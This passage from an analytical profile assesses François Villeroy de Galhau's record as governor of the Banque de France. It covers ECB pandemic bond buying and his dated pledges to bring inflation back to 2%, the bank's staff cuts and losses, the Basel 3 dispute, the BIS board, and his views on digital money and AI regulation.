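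PEPP was also more flexible than earlier programmes. The ECB normally divides its government bond purchases according to each country's share in its capital, but under PEPP it could temporarily buy more of the bonds that were in trouble.

In Le Figaro's *Nous transférons la charge de la dette et des retraites* (2026), Villeroy de Galhau recalled that the Council took its March 2020 decision to launch a new programme unanimously and in two hours, with everyone at home. He called it probably the most important decision in the history of the euro area. The ECB's *Meeting of 18 March 2020* (2020) reports that all members agreed that the ECB had to act forcefully, but that only "a large majority" supported a new programme, and some would have preferred to expand an existing one. Both accounts could be true if the doubters agreed in the end. Villeroy de Galhau had a vote that month, and nothing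 he has said suggests that he was one of them.

He credits the programme with helping to prevent a financial crisis. That is plausible, although governments were also spending heavily to keep firms and households afloat.

In June 2021 the Council of Economic Analysis, which advises the French prime minister, suggested that the ECB could send money directly to households as a last resort if inflation stayed too low. Villeroy de Galhau rejected the idea, according to Reuters' *French central bank rebuffs helicopter money suggestion* (2021), because it would leave a hole in the central bank's balance sheet and involve the bank in decisions that belong to governments and parliaments, at a time when households had already built up savings.

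### The promise to bring inflation down

Euro-area inflation passed the ECB's 2% target in the summer of 2021 and peaked at 10.6% in October 2022. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the ECB raised its deposit rate ten times, from −0.5% to 4%.

Villeroy de Galhau supported the ECB's rate rises. In an early 2023 speech, published by the Banque de France, he argued that inflation no longer came only from imported energy. It had spread through the domestic economy and might persist, so "monetary policy can and must respond". The ECB had by then raised rates by three percentage points, and he described the next stage as a long-distance race after a sprint. In April he warned that inflation might become entrenched but thought smaller steps might now be more appropriate, according to investingLive's *ECB's Villeroy says now face the risk of entrenched inflation* (2023).

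He also made a promise that central bankers usually avoid, by putting a date on the return to 2%. The date varied during 2023:

- In January, Villeroy de Galhau (2023), in *New Year wishes 2023*, gave a range from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025.
- In a television interview reported in Bloomberg's *ECB will do what's needed to bring down inflation, Villeroy says* (2023), he said the end of 2024 or the beginning of 2025, and called this "a commitment, not just a forecast".
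- In April, Villeroy de Galhau (2023), in *Letter to the President of the Republic*, undertook to defeat inflation "within the next two years".
- In September, the day after the last rate rise, he said "by 2025", according to MNI's *ECB Villeroy*.

Euro-area inflation was 2.4% in December 2024, 2.2% in April 2025 and about 2% for most of the rest of that year. He therefore kept the looser versions of his promise. Inflation was still about half a point above 2% at his earliest deadline, the beginning of 2025, although he had said only "toward 2%" when he set it. French inflation eventually fell much further, to 0.4% in January 2026.

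In February 2023, Villeroy de Galhau said there was no need to choose between fighting inflation and avoiding a recession (Bloomberg, 2023). He was roughly right, as the euro-area economy barely grew in 2023 but escaped the recession that many had expected.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in inflation the ECB achieved. Energy prices fell far below their 2022 peak, and inflation would have come down somewhat whatever the ECB did. Villeroy de Galhau did not claim all the credit. He borrowed a remark from General Joffre, the French commander in 1914, who said he did not know who had won the Battle of the Marne but knew who would have been blamed for losing it.

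The promise was also meant to help bring inflation down, because firms and workers who expect inflation to fall seek smaller increases in prices and wages. He later said that giving a date had simply put the ECB's phrase "over the medium term" into plain language. The date carried some risk for him personally, since he could not meet it alone, but it was in line with the ECB's forecasts.

### Was the ECB too late?

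Critics argue that years of bond buying fed the inflation, or that the ECB responded too slowly. When *Les Echos* raised the first point in a February 2026 interview, published by the Banque de France, Villeroy de Galhau replied that unconventional policy was not responsible. He said the ECB had faced two very unlikely shocks in a row, first the pandemic, which pushed prices down, and then the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which pushed them up, and that it had reacted as fast as it could. He also recalled that some people had thought it was doing too little in 2020, and that others still opposed raising rates in early 2022.

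The reply answers the criticism of bond buying better than the criticism that the ECB acted too late. Imported energy clearly explains much of the rise in prices, though loose monetary policy may also have contributed. But his letter of April 2023 dates the start of the inflation to late 2021, during the recovery from Covid and before Russia invaded Ukraine. The ECB first raised rates in July 2022, when inflation was above 8%, four months after the US Federal Reserve began raising its rates.

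Part of the delay resulted from the 2019 package, in which the Council had said it would stop adding to its bond holdings shortly before raising rates. It therefore had to wind down the purchases first. Villeroy de Galhau had opposed restarting those purchases but had supported the accompanying promise on rates. This experience may have contributed to his later doubts about long-dated promises, although he did not make the connection in *The Economist*.

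### From low inflation to an energy shock in 2026

When Villeroy de Galhau announced in February 2026 that he would leave early, he considered the battle against inflation won. Euro-area inflation had been 1.7% in January. The Council had just voted unanimously to keep its rate at 2%, the level reached after eight cuts, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. François Villeroy de Galhau* (2026). He told *Les Echos* that the risk of inflation being too low slightly outweighed the risk of it being too high. At the hearing on 18 February he pointed to the weak dollar and to Chinese goods. In the second half of 2025 the euro area had imported over 11% more from China by volume than a year earlier, at prices more than 10% lower.

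Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and energy prices soared. Inflation rose to 2.6% in March and 3% in April, according to investingLive's *Bank of France governor vows ECB will do whatever it takes* (2026).

His position changed quickly, but he did not call for an immediate rate rise. In early April he said the next move in rates was likely to be upwards. Later that month he told Semafor, in *ECB in 'no rush' to raise rates, French central bank chief says* (2026), that the ECB first needed a "critical mass of data" on how far the shock was spreading. A central bank can do nothing about the price of oil, but it can try to stop higher energy costs from feeding into other prices and wages. On 26 May, days before he left office, he told *Le Figaro* that he did not yet see such spillovers, and that the ECB would not hesitate to act if they appeared.

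After his departure, the ECB raised rates by a quarter of a point at its June meeting (The Brussels Times, *Rising energy costs push euro inflation to 3.2%, ECB head cautions*). By late October the rate was 2.5% (Euronews, *ECB holds rates at 2.5% on the day Lagarde announces her early exit*, 2026). Euro-area inflation was 3.7% in November, and another rate rise looked likely in December (The Irish Times, *Euro zone inflation eases but December rate hike still likely*, 2026).

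War made his February assessment out of date within weeks, though it would be harsh to blame him for not forecasting it. His caution in the spring is more open to debate. Core inflation, which excludes energy and food, was still only 2.5% in September, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB holds rates steady despite inflation surge and tightening financial conditions* (2026), while energy prices were almost 19% higher than a year earlier. The shock had therefore spread slowly, as he had hoped, though the rate rises he had wanted to delay may have helped a little.

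### Dove or pragmatist?

Journalists call central bankers who favour lower rates "doves" and those who favour higher rates "hawks". Reuters' *French central bank chief Villeroy to step down before term ends* (2026) describes Villeroy de Galhau as "a consistent voice for lower interest rates" and one of the Council's most outspoken doves. In 2019, however, BloombergQuint's *ECB’s Villeroy Voices QE Dissent, Says It’s Not Needed Now* put him in the "hawkish camp". He rejected both labels and called himself an "agile pragmatist" who responds to data and is ready to move fast.

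Villeroy de Galhau is better described as dovish than hawkish. The hawkish label was misleading even in 2019, because he opposed one tool while supporting a lower interest rate. He wanted smaller rate rises by the spring of 2023, worried more about low inflation in early 2026, and then wanted more evidence before raising rates. But he was not consistently dovish, since he backed the steepest series of rate rises in the ECB's history.

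"Agile pragmatist" is a fair description of how he changed course, though most central bankers would describe themselves that way. But when there was a real choice about interest rates, he usually leaned towards the lower one. Reuters noted that French policymakers tend to do so, and that low rates would help a country with France's debts. There is no good evidence that those debts motivated him, and he spent much of his time as governor telling French governments to borrow less.

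## Running the Banque de France and chairing the ACPR and the BIS board

Villeroy de Galhau had authority over the Banque de France that he lacked on the Governing Council, and he made the bank much smaller. He also chaired the ACPR and the BIS board, but had less control over them than people might expect of a chair.

### A smaller central bank

The Banque de France's *Activity Report 2015* records that the bank made 2.8 billion banknotes that year, rated the finances of about 250,000 companies and closed 237,000 applications from households that could not pay their debts. The bank had 96 branches, 21 economic centres and 73 smaller offices open to the public.

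Villeroy de Galhau's first strategic plan was "Ambitions 2020". In his foreword to the same report, he gave it three goals: to carry out the bank's tasks better, build on its services to the public and make the bank more prominent in economic debate. The contentious part was the accompanying reorganisation of the branch network, back-office work, computer systems and staff management. He acknowledged that some of these projects had started under Noyer. A second plan, "Building 2024 Together", continued the cuts, and the bank adopted another plan shortly before he left.

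The figures support his claim to have cut the staff by more than a quarter. The bank had 12,269 full-time equivalent staff in 2015, and *The challenges posed by AI from the perspective of the central bank* (Beau, 2026) puts the number of employees at nearly 9,000. That is a fall of about 27%, though the two counts may not be quite comparable. The ACPR, whose staff the Banque de France provides, grew slightly over the same period, from 1,028 to nearly 1,100, so the rest of the bank must have shrunk by about 30%.

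He told *Le Figaro*, in the interview published by the Banque de France, that the bank had also recruited 4,000 people. If so, about 7,000 must have left in about ten years. He reduced the staff by replacing only some of those who retired. He also said that the bank's running costs had fallen by 4% a year after inflation ("nearly 4%" in his February interview). Over ten years that would be a cut of about a third, which is plausible given how many staff the bank had lost and how many offices it had closed.

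He was most encouraged by the share of staff confident about the bank's future, which rose from 50% in 2014 to 69% in 2025. That is a good result for a period of cuts, but nearly half the staff had joined in the previous ten years, so the two surveys covered largely different people. Many of those who had seen their offices close had left by 2025.

### Objections to the cuts

In May 2021 Coquerel attacked a plan to close 13 of the Banque de France's 37 cash centres, which sort banknotes and supply them to commercial banks. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 81* (2021), he said the bank would hand some of this work to private firms and save only 0.9% of its pre-tax profit. He called the plan partial privatisation and said the labour inspectorate had contradicted the bank's description of staff departures as voluntary.

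Villeroy de Galhau replied that banknote use had already fallen by 40% and would fall further. He rejected the word "privatisation", saying that the Banque de France was one of the few central banks in Europe that still printed its own notes and distributed them nationwide. He promised a review in 2022, once the effects of the pandemic were clearer. In February 2026 he told deputies that the bank would keep at least one cash centre in each region for the next decade. Mainland France has 13 regions and the 2021 plan left 24 centres, so this pledge would still allow many closures.

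At the same 2026 hearing, Aurélien Le Coq, a deputy from La France insoumise, said the staff cuts had led to three suicides. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 069* (2026), he cited a consultancy that had found 38 confirmed cases of psychosocial risk, and internal reports that had raised their rating of this risk from "low" in 2015 to "major". Villeroy de Galhau answered that the link between the cuts and the suicides was false. Neither man offered evidence about the causes of the deaths. If Le Coq quoted the internal ratings correctly, they still matter, because average confidence can rise while some groups of staff are under severe strain.

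In a letter of 17 May 2024, released by the Banque de France (2024), Villeroy de Galhau protested at an article about his travel expenses that *Le Monde* had just put online. He had spent about €38,500 on official travel in 2023, most of it on flights. The three most expensive trips were to G20, IMF and G7 meetings in India, the United States and Japan. Hotels cost €9,882 for 35 nights, including one night in Davos at €862.

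These are modest sums for a central bank governor, and his explanations are convincing. He also asked whether the newspaper, under pressure from a union it quoted, was trying to block the bank's transformation, but he gave no evidence for this.

### Bond purchases and the bank's profits

Monetary policy affected the bank's accounts much more than the savings did. The Banque de France pays the state a dividend and tax on its profits. These payments rose from €4.5 billion in 2016 to €6.5 billion in 2019, mainly because of bond buying. The bank made 21% of the euro-area central banks' purchases in 2015 and kept buying for most of the following years.

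A central bank pays for bonds by crediting the accounts that commercial banks hold with it. It earns interest on the bonds and pays the deposit rate on the accounts. Suppose it holds €100 billion of bonds that yield 0.5%:

| Deposit rate | Income from bonds | Interest on deposits | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | €0.5 billion | €0.5 billion received | €1 billion profit |
| 4% | €0.5 billion | €4 billion paid | €3.5 billion loss |

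The example is simplified, since the ECB exempted part of the deposits from the negative rate, but it shows why profits collapsed when rates rose. The bonds had years left to run at low yields, while the cost of the deposits went up at once. In 2023 the Banque de France lost €12.4 billion, which it covered in full from a reserve built up in better years. In 2024 the reserve was no longer enough, and the bank reported a net loss of €7.7 billion, to be offset against future profits.

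Villeroy de Galhau deserves little credit for the large payments or blame for the losses. Both resulted from decisions the Governing Council made to control inflation, not to make money for the French state.

### Who supervises French banks

At the end of 2015 the ACPR supervised 777 authorised banks and 827 insurers and mutual insurers. It checks that they can pay what they owe, that they treat customers properly and that they guard against money laundering.

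The ACPR had given up the leading role in supervising the largest banks a year before Villeroy de Galhau arrived. Since November 2014 the ECB has supervised the euro area's most important banking groups, which numbered 123 in 2015. Villeroy de Galhau (2016) explained in *Presentation of the 2015 Annual Report* that each group had a joint team led by someone from the ECB, with a deputy from the national supervisor. The teams reviewed every bank by a common method. Consumer protection remained entirely national. In 2015 the ACPR carried out 42 inspections for the ECB and 204 of its own.

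As chairman of the ACPR, he could not decide alone how much capital the biggest French banks had to hold. He could also take part as a member of the ECB Governing Council, which formally adopts the ECB's supervisory decisions.

The ACPR has separate bodies for supervision, sanctions and dealing with failing institutions. The supervisory college, which Villeroy de Galhau chaired, oversees firms and can open disciplinary proceedings. The sanctions committee, which has its own president, hears the cases, so the people who bring a case do not judge it. In 2016 Villeroy de Galhau left it to Rémi Bouchez to present the committee's work, which had included five sanctions in 2015. A deputy governor could also chair in the governor's place. Beau (2025) used the title "Designate Chairman of the ACPR" in *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision*.

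Brexit added to the ACPR's work. Villeroy de Galhau (2026) writes in *Broadening the horizon* that the ACPR helped about 60 financial firms move business to Paris, which brought over 2,500 jobs and more than €220 billion of assets.

### The argument over Basel 3

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel rules set minimum capital as a share of the bank's assets, with each asset weighted for risk. A bank can use standard weights or, with its supervisor's approval, an "internal model" based on its own past losses. Large French banks rely heavily on such models, which generally produce lower weights and so reduce the capital the banks need.

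The December 2017 agreement, which completed Basel 3, limited this advantage with an "output floor". A bank must count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give, even if its own models give a lower figure. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €38 billion, the bank must count €72.5 billion.

In May 2021, with the European Commission about to propose the necessary laws, the deputies heard the banks and the governor a week apart. Philippe Brassac, president of the French Banking Federation, spoke first. He said that applying the agreement directly would add at least 20% to French banks' risk-weighted assets and tie up €70 billion of capital. At €15 of loans for each euro of capital, the banks would be unable to provide about €1,000 billion of lending, roughly as much as they were then lending to French companies. The Assemblée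 nationale's *Compte rendu n° 75* (2021) also records his objection that the standard weights were based on American mortgages, which are riskier than French home loans, and were too harsh on small firms without a credit rating, which are common in France. He agreed that this was lobbying, and said that the banks would adapt to whatever rules they were given.

Villeroy de Galhau wanted France to apply the agreement in full. In his opening statement, *Audition devant la Commission des finances* (Villeroy de Galhau, 2021), he estimated that it would raise capital requirements for the six main French banks by 12% to 17%. He said they could meet the increase by 2028 if they retained the usual portion of their profits, without issuing shares or changing their dividends. Several were planning share buybacks, which suggested that they did not think they were short of capital. He also told the deputies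 that the Americans had originally wanted a floor of 100%, which would have made internal models pointless, and he regarded 72.5% as the compromise that allowed banks to keep them permanently.

He had the stronger argument. Brassac's €1,000 billion was what the banks would have to forgo if they added no capital for years and kept their entire existing safety margin, and neither was likely. Villeroy de Galhau also rightly pointed out that French banks' capital ratios had more than doubled since 2011, and that lending to companies had still grown by about 6% a year from 2016 to 2019. The 20% jump he cited in lending to smaller firms in 2020 was weaker evidence, because the state had guaranteed many of those loans.

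The two men's positions were closer than they sounded. Villeroy de Galhau wanted to apply the floor to each banking group rather than to each subsidiary, which would reduce the increase from 17% to 12%. He also supported the French position that the floor should apply only to the common minimum requirements, not to the extra capital that supervisors demand from individual banks, and he wanted to keep Europe's lighter treatment of loans to small firms. Brassac told the deputies that his own recommendations were in line with the governor's views.

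That worried some deputies on the left. Jean-Louis Bricout thought that France and Germany were weakening the agreement. Dufrègne argued that internal models let the largest banks meet their ratios only on paper, and hoped that the governor would insist on strict application. Villeroy de Galhau replied that the models were legitimate but needed monitoring, and that the floor was meant to limit them.

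He wrongly expected the United States to apply the rules. When deputies asked whether Europe might end up applying them alone, he called the banks' fear unfounded and said that the Federal Reserve intended to impose them by the end of the year. He added that if the Americans did pull out, he would be the first to say that Europe should not go ahead alone. The EU passed its legislation in June 2024. In May 2026, in his last speech on the ACPR's annual report, he said that implementation was well advanced around the world except in the United Kingdom and the United States. He wanted Europe to permanently adjust its rules on banks' trading activities so that American banks would not gain an advantage, but he did not ask it to abandon the agreement.

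The European timetable had also slipped, with the last phase now due to end in 2033, so no one will be able to measure the full effect on lending for some time. The main French banks had raised their core capital ratio from an average of 12.5% in 2015 to 15.6% at the end of 2025. Villeroy de Galhau concluded that they had enough capital and that supervisors should now concentrate on simplifying the rules.

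### The BIS board and the climate network

Villeroy de Galhau chaired the BIS board from January 2022 until he left the Banque de France. He had a seat on the board by right as governor of the Banque de France, so he could not remain chair after leaving that post.

The board, made up of central bank governors, sets the BIS's strategy and appoints and oversees the general manager, who runs the institution. The chairman leads its meetings but cannot give orders to any central bank. The committee that writes the Basel rules is based at the BIS but answers to a separate group of governors and heads of supervision, so the post did not put Villeroy in charge of those rules. His influence came mostly from leading discussions among people who ran their own institutions, and it is no easier to measure than his influence at the ECB. The board's most visible decision in his time was to choose Pablo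 Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, as general manager from July 2025.

Under Villeroy de Galhau, the Banque de France was one of eight central banks and supervisors that founded the Network for Greening the Financial System in Paris in December 2017, and it provides the secretariat. He shares credit for the network with others, including Frank Elderson of the Dutch central bank, its first chairman. The network now has more than 150 members, which share methods for estimating what climate change and the move away from fossil fuels could cost banks and insurers.

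The ACPR put this into practice in 2020–21 with what he called the world's first climate stress test of financial institutions. He was also proud that international NGOs had three times ranked the Banque de France the greenest central bank in the G20. The ranking compares central banks with one another and does not measure how far any of them has reduced emissions in the wider economy.

### Digital money and artificial intelligence

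Villeroy de Galhau wanted central banks to issue two forms of digital money, a digital euro for the public and a "wholesale" version for banks and other financial firms. The firms would use it to pay one another for tokenised assets, such as shares and bonds that exist as entries on a shared digital ledger. Villeroy de Galhau (2025), in *Fintechs et souveraineté*, described the wholesale version as less well known but even more important.

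His main worry was stablecoins, privately issued tokens that are supposed to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. If Europeans settled their transactions in these, they would depend on foreign companies that European authorities did not regulate. The euro-area central banks were therefore preparing a pilot called Pontes, which would let firms settle tokenised assets in central bank money. A later project, Appia, would put central bank money, bank deposits and assets on one platform. He also urged European banks to issue tokens in euros. He said they could issue stablecoins, tokenised deposits or both, but Europe must not end up with neither. In May 2026 he expected the wholesale currency to be available from September, three months after his departure.

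He spoke about artificial intelligence more often towards the end of his term, though seldom in detail. In the February 2026 interview with *Les Echos*, he called the Banque de France a pioneer in AI among the euro area's central banks and said central banks had to innovate with it, but he gave no examples. In his October 2025 speech, he had called AI decisive for productivity, without estimating the gain. He had also warned that a few companies supplied most of the specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models, which could leave banks dangerously dependent on them. The government planned to put the ACPR in charge of enforcing the EU's AI Act for high-risk uses in finance. He welcomed this and promised to add as little as possible to firms' paperwork.

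By May 2026 he was more concerned about cyberattacks. He said a "quantum leap" in the performance of some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, showed that supervisors could take nothing for granted and would have to respond ever faster. In October 2025 the ACPR had set up a directorate for innovation, data and technological risk that combined the staff who dealt with new financial firms and those who supervised AI and cybersecurity.
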